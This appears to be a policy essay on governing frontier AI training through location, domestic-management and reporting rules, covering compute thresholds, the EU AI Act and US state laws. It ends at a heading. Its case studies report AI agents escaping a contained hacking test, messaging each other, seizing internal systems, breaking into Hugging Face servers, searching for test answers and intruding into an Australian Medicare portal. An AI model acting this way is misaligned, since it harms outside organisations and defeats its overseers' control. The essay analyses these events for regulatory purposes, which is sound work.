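# Requiring domestic management and reporting of frontier AI training

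## What it means for AI training to be domestic or reported

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is software that has learned from very large amounts of data and can write, program, answer questions and operate a computer. Few companies can afford to train one. Governments that want to oversee this work can restrict where the chips, the training or the finished model may be located. They can require that a company and managers within the country run the work. They can also require the company to tell a regulator what it is doing, wherever it does it.

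The word "domestic" obscures the differences between these requirements, because a model can be domestic in one respect and foreign in another. For example, a Californian company could train a model on chips in Abu Dhabi and sell it in Germany. Three governments would then have some claim to regulate it, and each would have a different kind of power over the company.

### From raw data to a working model

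The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers, the companies that train models, build a model in stages. They first collect and clean data. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) when its predictions are wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training includes further training on narrower material and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and the algorithm reinforces the behaviour that produced good answers. Developers usually alternate post-training with tests until they are satisfied with the results.

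Developers need not release a model to the public as soon as they have trained it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal deployment, where only the organisation that built a system can use it. A model deployed this way often runs with fewer safeguards than the version customers use, and may have permission to change the company's code or launch new training runs. Regulators can learn about a released product from user complaints, press reports and outside researchers' tests, but they have none of these sources for a model used only internally.

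The balance of training compute is shifting toward reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on pretraining, and that reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. In the pipeline that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured, reinforcement learning took 17% of all compute, excluding data that the team generated offline. A rule requiring domestic training therefore has to specify which stages it covers. Otherwise a company could pretrain at home and move the later stages abroad, even though they account for a growing part of the model's capability.

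The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the developers of these models, takes a broad view of what counts as part of a model. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the large pretraining run as the start of a model's life, and everything the same company later does to it as part of the same model. If a different company does the later training, it normally takes on a developer's duties only when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even this broad reading leaves out experiments and discarded runs, on which developers also spend heavily. Most R&D compute spending goes to work other than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

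Two companies often share the work of training a frontier model. The developer decides what to train and normally controls the weights. The compute provider owns or rents out the data centres and chips. Some developers are their own compute providers, while others are cloud customers that rent from a specialist or through a reseller. The compute provider knows how many chips a customer has and for how long, but may know little about what the customer is doing with them.

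### Measuring a run

Laws need some way to pick out a frontier run from the many smaller ones, and most use training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations in training, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the usual kind of large language model a simple approximation works well:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters (here, the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the sum of two steps. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same accounting for reinforcement learning,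 in which the model first writes an attempt (2N per token) and then trains on it (6N), for a total of about 8N operations per token.

In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take just over 10^25 FLOP, the point at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds further duties. The developer chooses both numbers before training, so the Commission expects it to calculate the compute before the pretraining run begins.

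Another method calculates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they actually reach. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, gives its training compute this way and separately counts the 32 chips that graded the model's answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. The method matters for oversight because a compute provider knows most of the inputs without looking at its customer's work. The least certain input is the fraction of peak speed. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning, so a provider that does not know which of these its customer is doing could be wrong by up to a factor of seven.

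People can also disagree about which computing to count. The Commission includes the computing used to produce synthetic training data, even data the developer threw away, but excludes safety tests and failed experiments. It allows a 30% error. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that many published estimates cover only the final pretraining run. Two honest estimates for the same model can therefore fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

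### Why laws use compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used 10^26 FLOP, and the AI Act uses 10^25. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives several reasons to use them. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and nobody can train a leading model without a great deal of it. Developers can estimate the number beforehand, and others can check it afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

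Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that lawmakers use compute because it is easy to define and measure, although it is often a poor guide to the harm a model does in a particular use. They would rather regulate the uses. A technical objection is that better prompting, fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve a model as much as a fivefold, and sometimes a twentyfold, increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost. A developer can also let the model use more compute for each answer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold laws it reviews imposes a duty based on that compute.

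These objections are strong against a law that would use compute alone to decide what safeguards a model needs, but weaker if the threshold only decides who has to report. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, takes roughly the latter approach, treating compute as a first filter to be followed by evaluations and risk assessments. Such a filter will still miss some dangerous models, and a fixed threshold will become outdated.

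### Location, management and reporting

A *location rule* governs where the chips, the training, the deployed model or the weights may be physically located. A company complies by keeping them in a permitted place. The owner's nationality makes no difference.

A *domestic-management rule* requires a legal entity or named managers within the regulator's jurisdiction to run the activity, though the machines may be anywhere. The AI Act requires most foreign developers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they offer a model there. This falls short of a domestic-management rule because the representative gives the regulator a local contact but does not direct the training.

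A *reporting rule* requires a company to tell a regulator about an activity, wherever it takes place, so a company can comply while training AI abroad. A company breaks the rule by failing to report or by reporting falsely.

A country could require domestic chips, resident managers or reporting without requiring the other two. It could forbid the export of its advanced chips but let a foreign company operate them remotely, with no local manager and nothing to report. It could instead license only developers whose chief executive lives in the country and answers personally for safety, and let them train abroad. California already requires reporting without the other two. Its SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and none of the duties that Kwon and Casper list from it concerns where the chips are or where the managers live.

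### On what ground can a government demand it?

The kind of rule determines what a company must do, but not which government may require it. Governments usually claim that authority on one of three grounds.

One basis for regulation is territory, under which a state regulates what happens within its borders, whoever does it. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Kwon and Casper count this limit among the law's weaknesses.

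A state can also regulate its own companies when they act abroad, based on their nationality. A company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, so this basis is weaker when the company works through a foreign subsidiary, which is legally a national of another state. The home government can still give orders to the parent company.

The third is sale into the market. A company that wants a country's customers accepts the country's rules, as makers of cars and medicines do. The AI Act works like this: it applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The Commission reads "placing on the market" widely. Access over the internet is enough, and so is a chatbot or a download, and even a model that no customer touches can qualify if the company uses it in processes essential to a service it sells. (The guidelines do not bind the courts.)

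Whatever its legal basis, a rule for a company abroad is harder to enforce than to write. A government can fine the company or bar it from the domestic market, but its inspectors cannot enter a foreign data centre without the host country's consent.

### Four cases

In the table below, "home" is the country that writes the rule. The location rule, which is the simplest, requires training to take place at home.

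| Case | Location rule | Domestic-management rule | Reporting rule | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US company trains in a Gulf data centre (home: US) | Forbids the run | Permits the run if the US company directs it; forbids it if only a Gulf subsidiary does | Binds the company | Nationality |
| A foreign company rents cloud capacity in the US (home: US) | Permits the run | Forbids the run unless a US entity or US-based managers direct it | Can bind the customer, the compute provider or both | Territory |
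| A company splits one run between home and another country | Depends on whether the law says "wholly" or "partly" | Permits the run if a home entity directs both halves | Binds the company; the law must say whether to count both halves | Territory, or nationality if the company is domestic |
| A foreign company trains abroad and sells at home | Has no hold on the training, unless home training is a condition of sale | Applies only as a condition of sale | Binds the seller | Sale into the market |

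The Gulf case is the clearest example of the definitions giving different results. The run is abroad but under American management, and the US government could require a full report on it. The Gulf state also has a claim to jurisdiction because the run is on its territory, and its law might restrict what the company hands over.

When a developer rents computing capacity, the cloud provider is the easiest company for regulators to reach, but the developer knows most about the training. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department therefore proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers identify foreign customers who train large models. The term "US cloud" is ambiguous because it can refer to the data centre's location or the provider's nationality. If an American provider's data centre is in Malaysia, only the provider's nationality ties it to the US.

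Split training runs were once rare, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods for spreading training over several data centres. Suppose a developer divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally between two countries, each with a threshold of 10^26. If each government counts only the computing on its own soil, each counts 6 × 10^25 and neither rule applies. Both rules would apply if each government counted the whole run, wherever it takes place. If each site holds a full copy of the model, a rule that weights must stay in the country forbids the split even where a rule on chips would allow it.

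A developer that trains a model abroad can avoid a rule that applies only when the model is sold in a jurisdiction by not selling it there. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product there anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties, even though it may know very little about how the model was trained.

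### Deployment follows the users

Where companies run inference, the computing a finished model uses to answer people, depends on different things from where they train. Pretraining needs a very large number of chips for a few months, and its location depends much more on power and available chips than on where the eventual customers live. A single answer needs far less computing, and any suitable data centre with a copy of the weights can produce it. Companies often keep copies near users to answer quickly or because customers want their data to stay in the country. The computing for individual answers adds up for a widely used model, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

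A country can host most of a model's everyday use without having hosted any of its training. A location rule on deployment would then put servers, usage records and a copy of the weights within inspectors' reach, while the training records and the engineers who understand them stay abroad. A location rule on training would bring those records and engineers within reach, but the finished weights can leave the country as a file.

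Reinforcement learning is hard to classify as either training or deployment. Much of it consists of the model generating attempts at tasks, which is the same sort of computing as answering a user, and a company could generate the attempts in one country and update the weights in another. A law that treats training and deployment differently has to specify whether generating these attempts counts as training. Under the Commission's general rule, it does, because the rule counts all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities.

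## Does keeping AI training within reach improve oversight?

Governments that want frontier training on their own soil mostly want legal reach, meaning the practical power to get information from a company, inspect it, give it orders and punish it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes one of the fuller cases for using that power early. Companies would notify the government before a frontier run, and in time would also submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. Auditors would get usage reports from the largest data centres, and inspectors might eventually check the chips. A government could then be fairly sure that nobody was carrying out a secret or unsafe run on its territory.

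The argument for keeping training at home has four steps:

1. Some serious harms can arise in training, testing or internal use, before any release.
2. Preventing them requires timely knowledge, access and the power to order a halt.
3. Those powers are strong inside a state's territory and weak outside it.
4. So keeping the activity inside improves oversight.

### Harm before release

A real incident now supports Premise 1, which previously rested on forecasts. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose site developers use to share models and datasets. (An agent is a model that operates a computer by itself, for example by running programs and visiting websites.) OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off some safeguards to measure this accurately. The agents escaped the closed environment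 meant to contain them and, according to Fortune (2026), searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to their test.

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that the company never planned to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part, running without its usual protections.

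About three weeks earlier, another internal agent had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending for OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the intrusion to the early morning of 19 June (still 18 June in the United States). The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records.

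| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI connects its agents to it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public hears of the intrusion | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Late September, from the prime minister |

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI system before the company knew whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

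The two incidents show that a model nobody outside the company can use may still harm outsiders. They are weaker evidence that the harm will be severe. Officials in Canberra rated the Medicare breach "low impact", and Hugging Face reported no tampering with the public models on its site. The two incidents were not isolated, since by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The case for expecting worse harm rests on the models becoming more capable, and on the agents having succeeded against Hugging Face, a company with its own security staff.

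A law that applies to a model only once it is released would have covered neither event. Some such laws might even make events like the first more frequent by requiring developers to test models for dangerous skills before release, which means running tests like the one at OpenAI.

Training is only part of the problem, though. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 paper on governing models after training, points out that a fairly modest model can become powerful once it has tools and a lasting memory. That can happen in a country that had no role in training the model.

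### Who knew, and who could have called a halt

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July.

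That left six days between an obvious failure and the harm. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours any case of agents seizing an internal system, a regulator would have known by 8 July. A regulator with the power to suspend the tests could then have prevented the break-in. So premise 2 looks right about what prevention required.

It is less clear that a regulator would have used the power. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages to each other meant. To act, a civil servant would have had to understand more from a short notice than those leaders did.

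The Medicare case is harder still. The delay between the intrusion and the prime minister's office hearing of it was 92 days, and it breaks into three parts:

- For up to 54 days, OpenAI itself did not know. It found the breach in a review covering billions of training and test runs.
- For at least another 29 days, OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not.
- For the last nine days, the news was making its way through the government.

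A duty to report promptly could have removed most of the 29 days. Shortening the first 54 days would have required someone to monitor the runs as they happened, which OpenAI says it now does. An inspector stationed at OpenAI's offices in June would have learned nothing, because there was nobody to ask. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. OpenAI gave that notice voluntarily and from the United States.

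The government was responsible for the final nine days of the delay. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. On 19 September a member of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety Institute, and nobody had. A better address would have helped, but someone still has to recognise which emails are important.

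#### Access without expertise

A regulator can have the legal powers it needs and still be unable to judge what it sees. In early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of records for incidents, using about 7,000 specialised chips. Few public bodies could repeat that search, so most would have to check the company's method and sample its results. That requires people who understand the systems about as well as the company's own staff do.

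Such people are hard to keep. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body for frontier models, lost its director in July after three months (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The centre works with developers through partnerships, so it needs their goodwill as well as its own experts.

Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but the company may limit what they review. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alarm of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July. OpenAI disclosed both events in its own report, but the independent reviewers were not asked to judge the decisions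 that mattered most. A regulator with a statutory right of access could have chosen its own dates.

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for licensing frontier models, would mean the regulator doesn't have to act faster than the developer, because nothing could go ahead without approval. The proposal is modelled on how the US aviation authority certifies aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before starting a training run above a compute threshold, and would have to submit a timeline, forecasts of the model's capabilities at each stage, and proof of its security measures. The regulator would monitor the training and agree on the tests that the finished model must pass. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, as the first of its five main difficulties, and the OpenAI cases suggest that this worry was justified. The scheme also requires more expertise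 than simple reporting. An understaffed regulator would either approve whatever it received or delay harmless work for months.

### What Australia could do about a company in San Francisco

Australia had good reason to use whatever reach it had, because the agent had entered a government system and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was publicly angry.

Australia had to ask OpenAI for information about the breach. The national signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI employees in Australia on 16 September, but the people who knew the details worked in San Francisco, so the agency helped arrange a call with them for the following week. The security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would "seek agreement" that OpenAI would not publicise the breach on its own. A regulator with power over the company would have had less need to seek its agreement.

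Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at a parliamentary committee hearing on 6 October and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon flew in, apologised, answered questions and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that giving notice was at their own discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

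Punishment was also doubtful. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes a task force that was to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. Six weeks later it was still unclear whether the access had broken the law in force at the time, according to Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), an Arabic article relaying the Associated Press. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, a reposted press report, says nobody expects OpenAI to face penalties. A law against hacking is hard to apply when an agent does something no human asked it to do, and having the servers in Sydney would not have solved that problem.

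The Australian case therefore seems to support the second half of premise 3, that powers are weak abroad. But the developer's location explains only part of the weakness, because Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report such incidents and could not have demanded a report from an Australian developer either.

OpenAI, its managers and Hugging Face were all in the United States, so the government already had all the reach that a location rule could offer, and the break-in still happened. When someone could have stopped the tests, the decision was up to OpenAI's on-call staff. Members of Congress introduced relevant bills only afterwards. One would set up testing before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Another would require developers to keep the technical means of shutting down their most powerful models.

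American officials acted effectively where they already had legal power. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to negotiate to restore access. The administration lifted the controls around the start of July. Premise 3 is therefore true only in a weaker form. Having training on its territory lets a state give its regulator strong powers over it, but the legislature still has to create those powers and fund staff to use them.

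### Market access as the alternative

The EU hosts only a small share of frontier training, yet it has more formal power over American developers than Australia had. It has this power because they want to sell in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

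The Commission can do all of this from Brussels. An evaluator can test a model over the internet, and a company that wants European customers has a strong reason to cooperate even if the Commission could never seize its chips. This considerably weakens premise 3 for the oversight of models on sale. Australia seems to have reached a similar conclusion. The plan Albanese announced on 10 November would set conditions for companies that want to run advanced AI in the country, including independent evaluations and rapid notice of incidents, and a regulator could impose penalties. Arab48's summary of the plan lists six duties, none of which requires companies to train in Australia. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

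Controlling market access works less well for the activity in premise 1. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so there was nothing to withdraw from sale. The Commission's broad reading of "placing on the market" covers some internal models, but probably not a research prototype. The Commission might still act over GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part and which OpenAI sells, by arguing that the developer's duties cover how it tests the model. OpenAI would probably dispute that argument.

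The penalty is also clumsy, because the EU can't withdraw a developer's model without taking it away from European businesses that rely on it. An order to suspend one internal test would not hurt those businesses. Regulators and developers both know this, so the threat of withdrawal is less believable for a minor breach. Fines are easier to use, but they come after the harm, and a six-day warning leaves little time for a dispute over jurisdiction.

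A company that stays out of the European market altogether avoids most of this oversight. That would be expensive for large commercial developers, but a developer funded by a foreign government might accept the cost.

### Access for one government, and its price

A location rule gives one government access partly by taking it from others. If the United States required American developers to do all their frontier training at home, a foreign regulator that might have inspected that training in a data centre on its own soil would lose the chance. This matters because the harm can fall on a country other than the developer's. It did in the Medicare breach, and American inspectors might have had little interest in a statistics portal in Canberra.

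Belfield responds by proposing that countries share the oversight through an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would check that each country's domestic regime met a common standard, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Such an agency would answer the objection, but Belfield expects that building such institutions may take years or decades, and the states that control the chips would have to accept inspections themselves. More modestly, the home regulator could pass on what it learns to other countries. They would then depend on the regulator to report promptly, much as Australia depended on OpenAI, but would keep their power over sales.

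A harder objection is that the government gaining this reach has interests in AI that go well beyond safety, and it may be one of the developer's largest customers. In early 2026 the US defence department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatens a company's government business, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The state was using its power as a buyer to try to remove a safeguard.

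Defenders of domestic training can fairly answer that the dispute did not depend on where Anthropic trained its models. The department could have applied the same label to a company with all its servers in Norway. They can also say that the remedy for abuse is to limit the power. A statute can restrict halt orders to listed safety grounds, let only an agency independent of the military issue them, and let a court review them within days. Reporting rules need similar limits, since a government can also misuse confidential information.

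That reply does not solve the problem. A company allowed to train in several countries can move some of its work if one government makes improper demands. A strict location rule prevents this. It also keeps the weights and the people who understand them where the same government can seize the weights or detain the people. This is less worrying if the courts are strong and the statute is narrow, but a law on the location of data centres will probably outlast the government that passes it. Oversight by several states is slower but offers some protection against a bad government.

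Many lawyers would object that a regulator does not need access to the servers if it has jurisdiction over the people who manage them. An American judge can order an American executive to stop a training run in the Gulf, and punish the executive for refusing. The US already does something similar with data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communications and cloud providers to answer a valid warrant for data in their control, even if they store it abroad. Engineers already start and stop training remotely, so an order can take effect within minutes.

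For a company that obeys the law, this seems right, and it makes a responsible domestic entity more useful than a domestic data centre. The weakness is that the regulator has to act through the manager, who, unlike a data centre, can leave the country. If the manager says the training run has stopped, the regulator cannot easily check. The country that hosts the data centre may also forbid the manager to hand over records, or may take control of the site.

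### What location still adds

Suppose a country already requires prompt reports and has a local entity whose managers answer for them. Also requiring training to take place there would have done little about either 2026 incident. OpenAI already had its headquarters and security team in the country with the best claim to oversee it. There was no early detection, no duty to report, and no official able to understand a report.

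Keeping training inside the country helps oversight most when the regulator has reason to doubt what companies report. Domestic inspectors can check a company's reports against its machines. Belfield suggests sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing. Some of these checks can be done remotely, but someone has to confirm that the listed chips are the ones in the building and that nobody has tampered with them. Remote tools also depend heavily on cooperation. *Beyond Training* reviews monitoring and enforcement methods and finds none adequate against a highly capable state running its own models.

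If a training site is domestic, officials can also stop a run by entering with a warrant or having the power cut. This matters if managers defy an order, or if a model has interfered with the controls they would normally use. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its agents had gained administrator access to parts of the company's infrastructure. It regained control, and outside security experts helped with the response. If it had not regained control, access to the building would have been more useful to officials than an order to the chief executive.

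Finally, when training takes place at home, no foreign host government can block an inspection or copy the weights during a dispute over jurisdiction. This benefit is largest when the country that would otherwise host the training is a rival, and small when it is an ally that would allow a joint inspection. An agreement with such an ally could secure much of the same access without requiring developers to move their training.

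## What AI developers and compute providers must report

Most reporting laws for frontier AI apply when a model is close to release or has already caused trouble. They require companies to document how they manage risk and to report incidents. The EU's AI Act is the only law now in force that can give a regulator notice of a training run before it starts, though the notice may arrive when the run is half finished. The United States came close to adopting a stricter rule in 2024.

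### The American plan for advance notice

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers and from the owners of computing clusters. Companies developing the largest models, or showing that they intended to, had to report their current and planned training, who owned the model weights, the security protecting the training and weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Developers, compute providers and anyone else who acquired, built or held a very large cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

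Biden's order set provisional reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, and a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a permanent version. A company would have to report every quarter if it was doing a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The report would be due 15 days after the quarter ended. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had nothing to declare after an earlier report would have to confirm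 this every quarter for seven quarters. The bureau thought no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds.

This proposal was unusual because it required developers to report planned training runs. A regulator who learns of a run in advance can ask about security before the developer has any weights to steal. The proposal also had a clear gap. It bound American citizens and residents, anyone located in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is not a branch, so a developer could have argued that the rule did not cover a run directed by such a subsidiary.

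President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the proposal. The bureau had received some answers from companies in a 2024 pilot survey, but the public never saw them.

### What cloud companies would have checked

A developer that rents chips leaves records with the cloud company. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies run "know your customer" checks, as banks do, on their foreign customers. The companies would have had to verify each customer's identity and keep the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. Their foreign resellers would have had to do the same.

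The proposal also required a cloud company to tell the department within 15 days if a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model with the potential for malicious hacking. The report would identify the customer, give the expected start and end of the training run, and estimate the computing involved.

A cloud company often cannot tell a training run from other work, and customers pay partly for that privacy. The proposal therefore started the reporting period when the provider had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. This protects honest providers but gives less honest ones a reason not to ask customers what they are running.

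A customer could also have avoided the check by setting up an American company to rent the chips. The larger problem is that the two Commerce proposals would almost never have covered the same run. American developers would have reported their own runs and cloud companies would have reported those of foreign customers, so the department could seldom have compared one report with another. The cluster reports would have helped a little by showing how much computing capacity existed at each site.

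None of the laws that governments have since passed for frontier models puts a comparable duty on compute providers. The duties fall on developers.

### Laws already passed

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The developer must include the information that shows this in the notification, and may also argue there that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer must also keep technical documentation that covers the computing used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give it to the Commission on request.

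California's SB 53 requires no such notice. It requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. It must send these summaries every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

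New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but puts more emphasis on checking compliance, through annual independent audits. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the New York law takes effect in January 2027 and the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

| Rule | Who reports | What, and by when | To whom | Maximum penalty |
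|---|---|---|---|---|
| US quarterly reports (proposed 2024, never in force) | US developers above 10^26 FLOP; owners of large clusters | Current activity and plans for six months, every quarter | Commerce Department | $10,000 fine or a year in prison for wilful refusal |
| US cloud checks (proposed 2024, never in force) | US cloud companies with foreign customers | Possible training of a large model, within 15 days | Commerce Department | $1 million fine or 20 years in prison for wilful violation |
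| EU AI Act | Developers above 10^25 FLOP that sell in the EU | Crossing the threshold, within two weeks of knowing; serious incidents without undue delay | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; internal-use summaries only from those with revenue above $500 million | Incidents within 15 days; summaries every three months | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
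| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers above 10^26 FLOP | Incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |

Under California's revenue test, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing is not a "large" developer. It therefore does not have to send the state summaries of internal use, even though its models are used only internally. It must still report incidents, but the law's fines do not apply to it.

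The American states also ask companies for different information than the Commission does. They mostly ask how a company manages risk, not which training runs it is doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that companies should implement and publish safety frameworks, but the consensus does not cover notice of individual runs. Outsiders can criticise a published framework more easily than a confidential notice, but a regulator cannot learn from it whether the company is currently training a model.

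### What counts as an incident

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, and California's is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

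When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they injured no one and did far less than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents' behaviour fell under the deception category, and a lawyer could argue either way. The agents were being tested on hacking skill at the time, but OpenAI had not designed the test to see whether they would escape. The intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal looks even less like a critical safety incident under this definition.

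The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that two members of Congress introduced that July, drops the injury requirement. It counts loss of control of a frontier model, or unauthorised access to its weights, as an incident even if no injury follows. The Hugging Face break-in would be much more likely to be covered under this definition. But a wider definition will also bring in more trivial reports, and staff may miss the important one among them.

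The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from the same week, would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident is covered only if it happens outside red-teaming or other structured testing and involves a system that the company offers to others. The bill would not have covered the break-in that prompted it, because the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

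Reporting deadlines also matter, because harm can follow a warning sign before the report is due. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had seized an internal service. California's 15-day deadline, counted from that discovery, would have run until 20 July, nine days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

### California's first year

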